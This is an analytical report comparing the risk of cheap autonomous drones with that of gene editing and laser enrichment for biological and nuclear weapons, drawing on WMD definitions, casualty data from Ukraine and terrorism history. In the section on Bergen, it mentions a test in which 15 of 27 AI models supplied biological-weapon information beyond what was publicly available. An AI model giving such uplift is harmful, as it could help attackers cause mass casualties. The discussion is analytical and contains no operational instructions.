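# Comparing the risk from drones with the risk from biological and nuclear weapons enabled by emerging technology

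## What is being compared, and what does it mean for a barrier to fall?

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD), in the usual arms-control sense, are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and anything of comparable destructive effect. For most of their history only states could build them, because few others had the necessary money, industry and scientists. Analysts disagree about which new technologies are most likely to change that. Some point to cheap autonomous drones, which they regard as a new WMD. Others reply that gene editing and laser enrichment of uranium matter more, because these could lower the barriers to biological and nuclear weapons further than drones do.

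Both positions involve artificial intelligence, either as software that steers a drone or as an assistant that supplies technical knowledge. Zarka (2026), in *Revolution or Evolution*, a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, notes that technology leaders have warned for several years that public AI tools might lower the barriers to dangerous weapons, but adds that some of these warnings may be overstated. Much of the disagreement depends on how writers define a weapon of mass destruction and what they count as one barrier falling "more" than another.

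### The three technologies

A drone is a vehicle, usually an aircraft, with no crew on board. Many armed drones still have a remote pilot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *In Defense of ‘WMD’* (Kallenborn, 2020) defines a drone swarm as a group of drones that communicate with one another to achieve common objectives, so a hundred drones under a hundred separate pilots are not a swarm. Simple drones are already widespread. The World Economic Forum (2022) observed that non-state actors (terrorist groups, militias, criminal organisations or individuals) can easily deploy small numbers of remotely piloted weapons, and that small numbers of home-made autonomous ones would not pose a very different threat. Choussat (2026) writes that 75 percent of some types of drone never reach their targets, but still considers drones to have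 been strategically decisive in Ukraine.

Gene editing means making targeted changes to the DNA of an existing organism. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Gene Editing* (2017) describes the best-known method, CRISPR-Cas9, as simple to use, inexpensive and relatively precise compared with earlier methods. Editing is one of several DNA techniques that have become cheaper over the same period. *Biology's tectonic shifts and novel risks*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes reading DNA (sequencing), writing it (synthesis) and altering it (editing). Synthesis builds DNA chemically from a written sequence, and laboratories usually order the DNA from a commercial supplier. Medicine and agriculture depend on all these techniques. The security worry is that someone could use them to make a pathogen, a disease-causing organism, more dangerous than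 it is in nature.

Laser enrichment could be used to make material for nuclear weapons. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with its own atomic weight) that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most reactor fuel and to around 90 percent for a typical weapon. Commercial plants today use centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by weight. A laser plant would instead use light that acts mainly on one isotope. The process nearest to commercial use is SILEX, which an Australian company developed. Non-proliferation specialists fear that a laser plant could be smaller than a centrifuge plant of equal output, and so easier to hide. The technology is not sold as a ready-made product, and the specialists are concerned about its use by states.

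### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

The standard international definition dates from 1948 and comes from the United Nations' Commission for Conventional Armaments. The Commission listed atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It then added "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other weapons on the list. The wording appears in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990). (Kallenborn, who relies on the same formula, dates it to 1946.)

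The final clause could cover drones, but it is unclear how destructive they would have to be. A new weapon could qualify by matching one of "the other weapons" instead of the atomic bomb, and lethal chemical weapons can kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion. Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, offered the same Commission a definition that named no technology. TIME's *ARMAMENTS* reported that it covered any invention that could kill and destroy as much as a natural disaster such as "a flood, a famine or an earthquake". Under Lindsay's definition, a drone swarm would qualify if it could kill and destroy on that scale.

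US criminal law defines "weapon of mass destruction" much more broadly. Title 18, section 2332a of the U.S. Code (2020) includes "any destructive device", a legal category that covers ordinary bombs, grenades and mines. A prosecutor can therefore charge someone with using a weapon of mass destruction over a home-made bomb that injures nobody. Congress wrote the section to set penalties, up to life imprisonment, or death if the crime kills someone, so it is a poor guide to how much harm a weapon can do. A news report that a suspect faces "WMD charges" may concern a device that no arms-control specialist would call a weapon of mass destruction.

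Critics want to drop the term "weapons of mass destruction". They argue that it groups chemical weapons with nuclear ones, and that this helped win support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a country accused of hiding chemical and biological weapons but not of having a nuclear arsenal. Many specialists prefer "CBRN", for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Kallenborn, a security consultant who often uses that abbreviation himself, concedes that it is less vague. But he thinks it is even worse at separating unlike things, because it classifies weapons by physical mechanism alone. An acid attack by a small group falls in the same class as a state's chemical arsenal. His main objection is that CBRN offers no way to decide how to classify a new weapon, so a drone swarm armed with explosives would fall outside the list however many people it could kill.

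Kallenborn also disputes that the label misleads the public, though his evidence here is weaker. He cites a 2012 Washington Post poll in which 17 percent of respondents favoured military intervention in Syria, and 63 percent did if the government used chemical weapons on civilians. The poll shows that people treat chemical weapons as special, but we would expect the same result if they confused them with nuclear weapons, so it does not prove the critics wrong.

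Kallenborn's argument about the practical stakes is stronger. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict weapons of mass destruction without defining them narrowly. He thinks it plausible that a fully autonomous swarm belongs in that category, because it could cause mass destruction and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. If it does, the treaties prohibit their parties from stationing one in orbit or on the ocean floor.

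A rival definition comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre (2020) defines a weapon of mass destruction as one with which a single person can directly cause many deaths with very little supporting organisation. With guns, tanks and aircraft, deaths rise roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing, but with some anti-personnel autonomous weapons they would not. Aguirre, who writes for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, believes these weapons discriminate among targets much better than other weapons of mass destruction do, and will improve. Kallenborn applies the same label partly because of the opposite belief, which suggests that little can be inferred from the label alone about what a swarm would do.

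Aguirre's test also applies only to the moment of use. A nuclear weapon passes it because a few people can launch one, although building one may take thousands. Building matters most in a discussion of barriers.

| Definition | One drone carrying a small bomb | A large, armed autonomous swarm |
|---|---|---|
| UN formula, 1948 | No | Only if its effect is comparable to that of a listed weapon |
| US criminal law | Yes | Yes |
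| CBRN | No | No, if it carries only explosives |
| Aguirre | No | Yes, if one person can direct it to kill many |

These differences can decide the dispute before anyone looks at evidence. On the CBRN list, a drone carrying explosives is not a weapon of mass destruction, so drones can lower the barriers to such weapons only indirectly, for instance by helping to deliver one. The claim for gene editing and laser enrichment is then true almost by definition. On Aguirre's reading, a suitable swarm is itself a weapon of mass destruction, so the claim could be false.

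### Scale and likelihood

It helps to compare weapons by how many people they could kill rather than by their label. A mass-casualty attack kills or injures many people at once, from dozens to thousands, and writers differ on the minimum number. A global catastrophe kills a substantial share of humanity, commonly set at 10 percent or more, which is now over 800 million people. By Kallenborn's figures, the atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki killed between 39,000 and more than 50,000 people, so even a nuclear attack on a city can kill thousands of times fewer people than a global catastrophe would. Anyone arguing that nuclear weapons or pathogens are worse than drones needs to specify whether they mean one bomb or a large nuclear war, a local outbreak or a pandemic.

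Likelihood is separate from severity and often less certain. For a nuclear war between major powers, Aguirre gives a likely toll of 1 to 7 billion deaths in the first year and cites estimates of its probability over the next few decades that range from about 0.5 to 20 percent. The highest probability is about forty times the lowest, compared with seven times for the death toll. Someone who calls drones the greater threat may mean that drone attacks are more likely, while someone who disagrees may mean that a pandemic would be worse, and both can be right. Analysts sometimes multiply probability by death toll to estimate expected deaths, but the result is uncertain because both inputs are.

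### Kinds of barrier

A barrier is anything that keeps an actor from having a working weapon. The main kinds are:

- materials, such as enriched uranium
- equipment, from laboratory instruments to an enrichment plant
- money
- knowledge, which includes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and from colleagues and that written instructions do not fully convey
- delivery, meaning a way to bring the weapon's effects to its target
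- the need for secrecy, since a project that others discover may not survive.

An actor has to get past all of these barriers, so removing one changes little if another remains. The most important barrier differs from weapon to weapon. *AI and cheap weapons*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, contrasts biological weapons, where expertise is the main obstacle, with nuclear weapons, where an actor with free expert advice would still face the physical demands of enrichment and large-scale manufacturing. The essay's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had plenty of money but still struggled to make biological weapons work. If this is right, technology that supplies knowledge should matter more for biological weapons, and technology that makes enrichment plants smaller should matter more for nuclear weapons.

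Lowering barriers to developing and using WMD is one of four effects that the National Defense University's *WMD in the Digital Age* attributes to emerging technologies. The others are opening new pathways to WMD, reducing the risk of detection, and offering new ways to cause mass effects. Gene editing and laser enrichment belong mainly under the first three, because they concern existing kinds of weapon. The argument for treating drones as a mass-killing weapon falls under the fourth.

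### The level of a barrier and the change in it

A technology can lower one barrier more than another and still leave it the higher of the two. In an invented example, some years of progress raise the number of groups able to mount a drone attack tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000, and the number able to make a dangerous pathogen a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000.

| Invented figures | Able before | Able after | Growth | Groups added |
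|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone attack | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times | 90,000 |
| Dangerous pathogen | 10 | 1,000 | 100 times | 990 |

The barrier to the pathogen fell much further in proportion, since the number of groups able to make it grew a hundredfold, while the number able to mount the drone attack grew tenfold. Yet a hundred times as many groups can still mount the drone attack as can make the pathogen, and progress in drones added about 90 times as many capable groups as progress in biotechnology did. This table could support both the claim that biotechnology "lowers the barrier more" and the claim that drones are "the more accessible threat".

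Which of them has the better argument for spending money on prevention depends on figures missing from the table. If every new group were equally likely to attack, the average pathogen attack would need to kill about 90 times as many people as the average drone attack for the two increases to be equally dangerous. Pathogen attacks could easily reach that ratio if the pathogen could cause a pandemic, but it would be very hard to reach if most attempts failed. In reality, some groups that could attack are also more likely to try than others.

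Measuring growth proportionally also makes the increase look larger for a technology that starts from almost nothing. When many groups can already do something, there is little room for a hundredfold increase, and small drone attacks have been easy for some time. A fairer comparison would use the same scale of harm for drones as for biological and nuclear weapons. The number of groups able to kill thousands of people with drones may be close to zero today, in which case that barrier could still fall a long way. Choussat is referring to this barrier when arguing that few obstacles remain to the mass deployment of drones intended for mass destruction. The fact that anyone can buy a drone is not evidence for or against that argument.

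### An early official version of the claim

On 9 February 2016 James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, gave the Senate the intelligence agencies' annual survey of worldwide threats. The chapter of his written statement on "Weapons of Mass Destruction and Proliferation" has six entries (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2016). Five cover familiar subjects: North Korea's weapons programmes, China's nuclear forces, a Russian cruise missile, chemical weapons in Syria and Iraq, and Iran. The sixth covers genome editing.

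In the one-paragraph entry, Clapper wrote that research in countries with different regulatory or ethical standards from those of the West "probably increases the risk of the creation of potentially harmful biological agents or products". He cited the technology's low cost, wide distribution and fast development, and warned that deliberate or unintentional misuse might have far-reaching economic and security consequences. He also discussed a separate issue, biologists' worry over heritable changes to human beings. He ended by cautioning that researchers would probably continue to have trouble getting the results they wanted, partly because of the technical limits of the available editing systems.

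The headline of the Genetic Literacy Project's excerpt from a news article, *US Government warns gene editing could be used as weapon of mass destruction*, is a statement Clapper did not make. He placed gene editing in a chapter about such weapons without calling it one, and none of the six entries compares it with drones. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, whom the article quotes, agreed "in one sense" that gene editing could be a weapon. Clapper's paragraph is evidence that senior officials took the falling cost of biotechnology seriously by early 2016, but it does not estimate how many more people could make a biological weapon as a result.

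By contrast, in the same chapter's entry on Iran, Clapper judged that the country faced no insurmountable technical barrier to producing a nuclear weapon, which made political will "the central issue". He also said the 2015 nuclear agreement had lengthened the time Iran would need to produce the material for a weapon from a few months to about a year. For a state in that position, a new enrichment technology would have less effect on whether it could build a weapon than on how quickly and secretly it could do so.

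## What harm have drones, biological weapons and nuclear weapons done so far?

Drones now kill and wound far more people each year than biological or nuclear weapons, and nearly all the victims are soldiers or civilians in war zones. The only two nuclear attacks, both in 1945, each killed tens of thousands of people. Terrorists have killed very few people with biological weapons. Japan's use of disease as a weapon during its war in China was the deadliest in modern times.

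### Soldiers in Ukraine

Most of the evidence on harm from drones comes from the war in Ukraine. The French Institute of International Relations estimates that drones caused less than 10 percent of casualties (killed and wounded) there in 2022 and up to 80 percent in 2025, according to Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). A Latvian intelligence service puts the share at 70 to 80 percent on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). *Drones are changing the face of warfare, including battlefield medicine* (Price, 2026) mentions estimates above 80 percent.

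The most useful check on these figures comes from Russian military doctors, who interviewed about 6,000 wounded soldiers and attributed more than 75 percent of the injuries to drones, 20 percent to artillery and 4 percent to small arms. The Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET described their study in *Over 75% of Russian occupiers’ injuries are caused by Ukrainian UAV strikes*. The doctors had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm done by Ukrainian drones. But they interviewed only soldiers who lived long enough to be treated, so the study does not measure what kills soldiers outright.

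Absolute numbers are less certain than shares. Ukraine's Defence Ministry claims that Ukrainian drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). The ministry benefits from a high number, but even a tenth of its total would be about 30,000 people killed or wounded in ten months.

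The war would not necessarily have 80 percent fewer casualties without drones, because they have taken over much of the work that artillery and tanks did earlier, and shells would otherwise have hit some of the same soldiers. But drones also make wounds from other weapons deadlier by attacking the vehicles that collect the wounded. The chief doctor of a military hospital in Kharkiv told Reuters that evacuation now took more than three days on average.

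Drone casualties in Ukraine come from a very large number of small strikes. Thousands of drones, many costing only several hundred dollars, fly each day along a front of 1,200 kilometres. One Ukrainian soldier told Reuters he had seen 54 drones attack a single target within an hour. Two national armies, with factories and trained pilots, are needed to sustain these attacks, so the casualty total is a poor guide to how many people a small group could kill in one attack.

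### Civilians in Ukraine

*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, covers October and has the latest detailed count of civilian casualties. The mission counts only casualties it can verify, so its figures are minimums.

| Weapon, October 2026 | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
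| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Aerial glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 18% |
| Everything else | 35 | 162 | 8% |
| Total | 372 | 1,981 | 100% |

Short-range drones, which pilots mostly fly near the front line, caused slightly more casualties than glide bombs but fewer deaths. The first row combines long-range drones with missiles, so the table gives only a range for deaths from all drones: they could have killed between 68 and 245 civilians that month.

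The monthly civilian death toll from short-range drones in Ukraine has risen. They killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, or about ten deaths a month, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). In August 2025 they killed 58 civilians and caused more civilian casualties than any other weapon, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Short and Long-Range Weapons Devastate Lives* (2025). In October they killed 68, although casualties in the Kherson region had fallen, perhaps partly because of a temporary local ceasefire.

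The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that tracks the war in Ukraine through open sources, found that drones of all ranges killed at least 1,376 civilians and wounded at least 10,089 in 2025. UNN's *2025 became the deadliest year for Ukrainians* reported that drones caused more of these casualties than all other weapons combined, and almost three times as many as in 2024.

The Conflict Intelligence Team places 79 percent of all civilian casualties in territory that Ukraine controls, while the UN's figure is 97 percent. Much of the gap is probably because the UN mission cannot verify most reports from Russia or occupied areas. For October 2026, it confirmed 12 civilian deaths in occupied territory, where Russian authorities had reported at least 90. The UN therefore probably undercounts the civilians killed by Ukrainian drones and other weapons.

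Weapons of all kinds have killed almost 18,000 civilians in Ukraine since February 2022, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026). Drones cause a large share of the war's casualties, but older weapons can still kill more people in one strike. In one of the worst attacks, on 2 November 2026, bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha where people had gathered to receive aid, and Ukrainian authorities reported 72 dead.

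### Drone attacks by non-state actors

Outside war zones, most drone plots have failed. In *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Paterson and Khalil (2026) found that violent plots involving drones had risen sharply in five years. Police stopped most of the plots in the brief. US authorities stopped two in 2024, and Belgian authorities stopped one against elected officials in October 2025. A month later, Australian police arrested seven people in Queensland. Attackers using drones failed to assassinate President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in 2018 and the Iraqi prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, in 2021.

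In other cases the drone was only an aid. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 had used one to survey his targets, but he killed with guns. Paterson and Khalil accept that domestic extremists will not match military drones, but expect them to borrow ideas from the war in Ukraine. A rise in known plots is evidence of interest, though some of the rise may come from closer police attention. Nobody can tell how many people a foiled plot would have killed.

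Insurgents have had more success with drones. In late October 2025 the Islamic State West Africa Province attacked four Nigerian army positions at once, using armed drones among other weapons. The attacks killed five soldiers, and Nigerian troops killed 50 of the attackers, according to *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026), an article first published in US Africa Command's magazine. The article also cites a Moroccan think tank that counted more than 30 drone attacks in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, between September 2023 and June 2025. About 82 percent of them came in the last four months of that period.

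One of those attacks killed more than 100 soldiers at a Malian army base in Boulikessi. The attackers belonged to Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin, an al-Qaeda affiliate. Solano does not separate the deaths caused by drones from those caused by fighters on the ground. The death toll of about 1,200 from Hamas's assault on Israel on 7 October 2023 also combines the two. Paterson and Khalil report that Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in the assault. The drones helped delay Israel's response, but gunmen did most of the killing.

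The deadliest attacks in which drones clearly caused the deaths took place in civil wars. In October 2023 drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, and killed at least 89 people by the government's count. No group claimed responsibility. In December 2025 drone strikes on the Sudanese town of Kalogi killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Sudanese officials blamed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that controls territory and has military-grade drones.

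These were mass-casualty attacks, but towards the lower end of the scale. By comparison, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners on 11 September 2001.

### Biological weapons

States have caused most of the harm from biological weapons. Japan's army deliberately spread disease in China in the 1930s and 1940s. Some historians estimate that this killed hundreds of thousands of people, but the records are poor and estimates vary widely. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

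The largest biological attack by a non-state group in the United States killed nobody, but it injured enough people to count as a mass-casualty attack. In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill in The Dalles, Oregon, to try to sway a local election. Health officials at first took it for an ordinary outbreak of food poisoning, and the truth came out only about a year later. The delay suggests that other small attacks may have been mistaken for natural disease.

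Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, tried repeatedly to use biological weapons between 1990 and 1995 and failed each time. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) attributes the failures to crude delivery methods and strains that did not cause disease. The cult's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 did more harm, killing 12 people by Ackerman and Jacome's count (other sources give 13) and injuring more than 1,000.

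In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist in the US government's biodefence programme, had acted alone. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the expertise and laboratory access that most terrorists lack, and still killed fewer people than many gunmen have.

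When US forces entered Afghanistan after the 2001 attacks, they found laboratories where al-Qaeda was researching chemical and biological agents and uncovered the group's contacts with Pakistani nuclear scientists, according to Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*. Harmouch argues that these discoveries show the group's interest was more than theoretical. The programme still produced no mass-casualty attack.

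### Nuclear weapons

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of how many people the bombings had killed by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to about 210,000. No drone attack or terrorist biological attack has killed nearly as many people as either bombing. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, but fallout from nuclear tests has also harmed people.

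No terrorist group has ever carried out a nuclear attack. A 2017 analysis from the National Defense University noted that specialists disagree about why, and suggested that terrorists may be much less likely to attempt one than most analysts and policymakers expect. The reason matters for forecasting because easier enrichment would raise the danger much more if groups want a bomb but cannot get the material than if few groups want one.

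In 2018, a contributor to NDU Press' *PRISM Volume 7, no 3* put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack in the following decade at slightly above 50%, but none has occurred in the eight years since.

### The count of 525 incidents

Death counts leave out failed attempts. *Small Groups, Big Weapons* (Hummel and Burpo, 2020), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, counted 525 incidents over 26 years in which non-state actors were involved with nuclear, biological or chemical agents. Hummel and Burpo judged these incidents to be small in scale compared with terrorist attacks using conventional weapons.

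The number should be interpreted with some care. It comes from a University of Maryland database that Ackerman and Jacome had described two years earlier, with the following breakdown.

| Type of agent | Events |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 400 |
| Biological | 107 |
| Radiological | 55 |
| Nuclear | 18 |
| Total by type | 580 |
| Separate incidents | 517 |

The total by type exceeds the number of incidents because some incidents involved more than one type of agent. Hummel and Burpo left out the radiological events and added up the other three types, so their total of 525 probably includes some incidents twice. Their dates are also inconsistent. Their summary gives 26 years, which fits the database's span from 1990 to 2016, but their main text gives 1996 to 2016.

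A bigger problem is the database's broad definition of an incident, which covers pursuing a weapon as well as trying to use one. None of the 18 nuclear events involved a working bomb. More than three quarters of the 525 events were chemical, so the total is poor evidence of a biological or nuclear threat. Many of the chemical events came from one conflict, in Iraq and Syria, where Hummel and Burpo report 76 chemical attacks between 2014 and 2017.

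Ackerman and Jacome concluded in 2018 that no non-state actor had ever carried out an unequivocal WMD attack. They counted only attacks that did more harm than all but the largest conventional attacks. They considered the Tokyo attack and the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, among the closest cases. The leak killed several thousand people. The plant's owner blamed sabotage, but many investigators blamed negligence, which would make it an accident rather than an attack.

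### Bergen's argument that the picture has changed

Peter Bergen, an American terrorism analyst, argued in September 2026 that governments exaggerated the danger of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction after 2001, but that the danger is becoming real. In his account, the anthrax letters and al-Qaeda's contact with a Pakistani nuclear scientist made senior US officials expect terrorists to obtain such weapons. That fear contributed to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons, and the war and the civil conflict that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members.

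Over the next two decades, terrorists made only crude chemical weapons. Bergen's best example is the Islamic State, which at its height taxed a population larger than New York City's and drew recruits from many countries, but never built an effective programme. He also points out that simple methods kill more people. One gunman murdered 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as died from the anthrax letters.

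Bergen believes that AI and synthetic biology (the design and construction of new or altered organisms) will probably let terrorists create pathogens that earlier militants could not. He cites an announcement in August 2026 that Stanford scientists had used AI to design 16 new viruses and then made them. The viruses were not pathogens. He also cites a test of 27 AI models in which 15 supplied information about biological weapons that went beyond what was publicly available. He adds that terrorist groups often recruit people with scientific or technical degrees, who could use these tools.

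Bergen finds the new warnings more credible than the old ones because they come from the heads of AI companies instead of politicians. This is the weakest part of his case. Company heads know what their models can do, but they seldom know much about weapons programmes, and a reputation for building powerful systems can help a company sell them. The tests of the models are better evidence, but he concedes that creating new viruses is still very complex and needs special laboratories.

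His history and his forecast are compatible. Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State failed without today's AI tools, so we cannot infer from their failures how well a similar group would do with those tools. But money and educated recruits were not enough for either group, which is a good reason to ask for evidence that AI helps with the practical work.

### Estimating the risk of something that has not happened

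A few decades without an attack rule out only fairly high annual probabilities. The table gives the chance that 36 years would pass without a nuclear terrorist attack if the probability of one had been the same every year since 1990, when the Maryland database begins.

| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of 36 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 83% |
| 2% | 48% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 8% | 5% |

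An annual risk of 8 percent looks unlikely given the record, but 2 percent is plausible. At 2 percent a year, there would be about an even chance of going 36 years without an attack, and so also about an even chance of at least one attack in the next 36 years. Eight years without an attack would be only weak evidence against the 2018 forecast. An even chance of an attack over ten years works out at about 7 percent a year, which would still leave a 57 percent chance of no attack in the first eight years.

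The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which gene editing, AI and laser enrichment make doubtful. If biological or nuclear weapons have recently become easier to make, only the few years since then are a useful guide to the current risk. Analysts also disagree about how to compare a small, uncertain chance of a huge disaster with frequent smaller attacks.

The record of harm from drones is much fuller, at least for small attacks. Drones will almost certainly keep killing soldiers and civilians in Ukraine for as long as the fighting lasts. But no single drone attack is known to have killed thousands of people. Someone who dismisses biological terrorism because it has never killed on that scale would have to dismiss the idea of drones as weapons of mass destruction for the same reason.

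## Could drones kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction?

A state with a large drone industry could probably kill many thousands of civilians with autonomous drones, though none is known to have tried. A terrorist group would find it much harder because it would have to build or obtain a very large number of drones in secret. Most of the worst cases that analysts describe involve one city, so they are closer in scale to a single atomic bomb than to a nuclear war or a pandemic.

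### Kallenborn's three tests

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, identified three differences between weapons of mass destruction and other weapons. Weapons of mass destruction do more harm, cannot spare civilians, and cause harm in unusual ways, such as disease or radiation. Kallenborn then assessed drone swarms on each point.

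Kallenborn argues that a swarm can pass any threshold of harm, because its owner can always add more drones. He sees the software that coordinates them as the main limit on a swarm's size. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he pointed out that Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. This is limited evidence, because a central computer usually directs the drones in such displays, so they are not a swarm by his own definition, and nobody is shooting at them. A better example from his study is a US military test in January 2017, in which 103 small unarmed drones made decisions collectively.

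Kallenborn's concern about sparing civilians applies only to fully autonomous armed swarms, since a human operator can choose to hold fire. An autonomous weapon has to tell a rifle from a rake, perhaps in rain or shadow, and then work out whether the person holding the rifle is a soldier, a farmer or a wounded man whom the laws of war protect. Kallenborn cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who in 2012 expected machines to manage this only in narrow circumstances within the next 50 years. Another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, thinks machines could eventually do better than soldiers, partly because they do not panic and can risk waiting before they fire.

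Kallenborn accepts that better technology may reduce the problem. This part of his case is the most likely to go out of date, because Sharkey made his forecast before most of the recent progress in machine vision. Better recognition would not make the weapon safe, because an owner who wanted to kill civilians could use it to find them.

Swarms fail the third test, because drones usually carry ordinary weapons. Kallenborn still classifies armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they pass the first two. He concedes that they are less lethal than the traditional kinds, that there are many more defences against them, and that nobody seems to have used a true swarm in an attack. The nearest case he found was in January 2018, when 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia reported no injuries. A group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed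 a missile launcher worth about $400 million, but Kallenborn could not confirm this.

His argument about thresholds is weaker than it seems, because an army with enough rifles or artillery shells could also pass any threshold, and we do not call those weapons of mass destruction. By his figures, chemical weapons killed about 90,000 people in the First World War and injured more than a million. Drones in Ukraine may already have caused casualties on a similar scale, given the Defence Ministry's claim of 302,000 Russians killed or wounded in ten months. But artillery did far more harm than gas in the First World War, so total casualties over a long war are a poor test of whether a weapon is one of mass destruction. A more useful measure is how many people, and how much money and time, an attacker needs for each additional death.

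### Killing without pilots

Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets one person kill many without an army. An attacker with piloted drones needs more pilots to launch more of them at once. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, arguing that a small terrorist group can fly only a few piloted drones but could launch a very large number of autonomous ones. He expects small numbers of home-made weapons to raise the death toll of "atrocity" attacks from the tens to the hundreds. For large numbers of weapons, he gives a range from tens of thousands of casualties to, eventually, millions.

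The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* argues that as autonomous weapons proliferate, someone who wants to cause havoc is more likely to get hold of them, and that person would no longer need many helpers.

Autonomy does not remove all the helpers, though. People still have to build, test, store and prepare the drones.

Choussat gives a reason to think such weapons are close. Soldiers need drones that can recognise a camouflaged ally, ignore decoys and find the weak point of an armoured vehicle, which only humans can do reliably for now. A drone used to kill civilians at random needs none of these skills, so drones capable of a massacre could arrive before drones that can replace military pilots. In Choussat's scenario, autonomous drones attack anyone they find in a city, and many more people die because they cannot safely leave shelter to get food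 or medical help.

The point about recognition is sound, since detecting a person is easier than identifying an enemy. But an attack on this scale would also require drones to find their way around a city and into buildings. Choussat reports that drones able to explore buildings typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, and argues that a disposable version could be far cheaper. He extrapolates from separate demonstrations and cites no cheap weapon that combines these abilities. He regards the remaining work as mostly integration, but that can be slow, and a secret group would have few chances to test the result.

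### How autonomous drones are in late 2026

Most small attack drones in Ukraine still have human pilots. Choussat wrote in July 2026 that the pilot steers by radio or through a fibre-optic cable, and that software takes over only for the last part of the flight. Jamming is a large part of the reason for that software, because a drone that can finish the attack alone may still hit its target if the enemy cuts the radio link.

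The use of AI in drones has grown quickly. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported that in a June 2025 attack, drones used AI to find and strike their targets after losing their signal. It also cited the Institute for the Study of War's finding that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. By January 2026, both sides had drones that sometimes completed the final seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. In November, *KI am Schlachtfeld* (Fuchs, 2026) described both armies as using drones in huge numbers and increasingly flying them with the help of AI.

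Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Russia's first known use of AI in the war was a fake video of President Zelenskyy in March 2022, and that within three years Russia had partly integrated AI into drones that strike cities.

Accounts differ on how much the operator still does. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication", September 2026) that AI helps drones to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. A Radio Svoboda article by Martyshchenko has "already without an operator" in its headline and quotes a soldier who says the software can pick out a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see.

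These accounts are compatible because software can take over the search and the final approach while a person still decides where to send the drone and whether to attack. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier study by the American think tank CSIS, described a similar division. It found significant progress in partial autonomy, but called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and judged human oversight critical in decisions to attack.

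Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting decisions completely.

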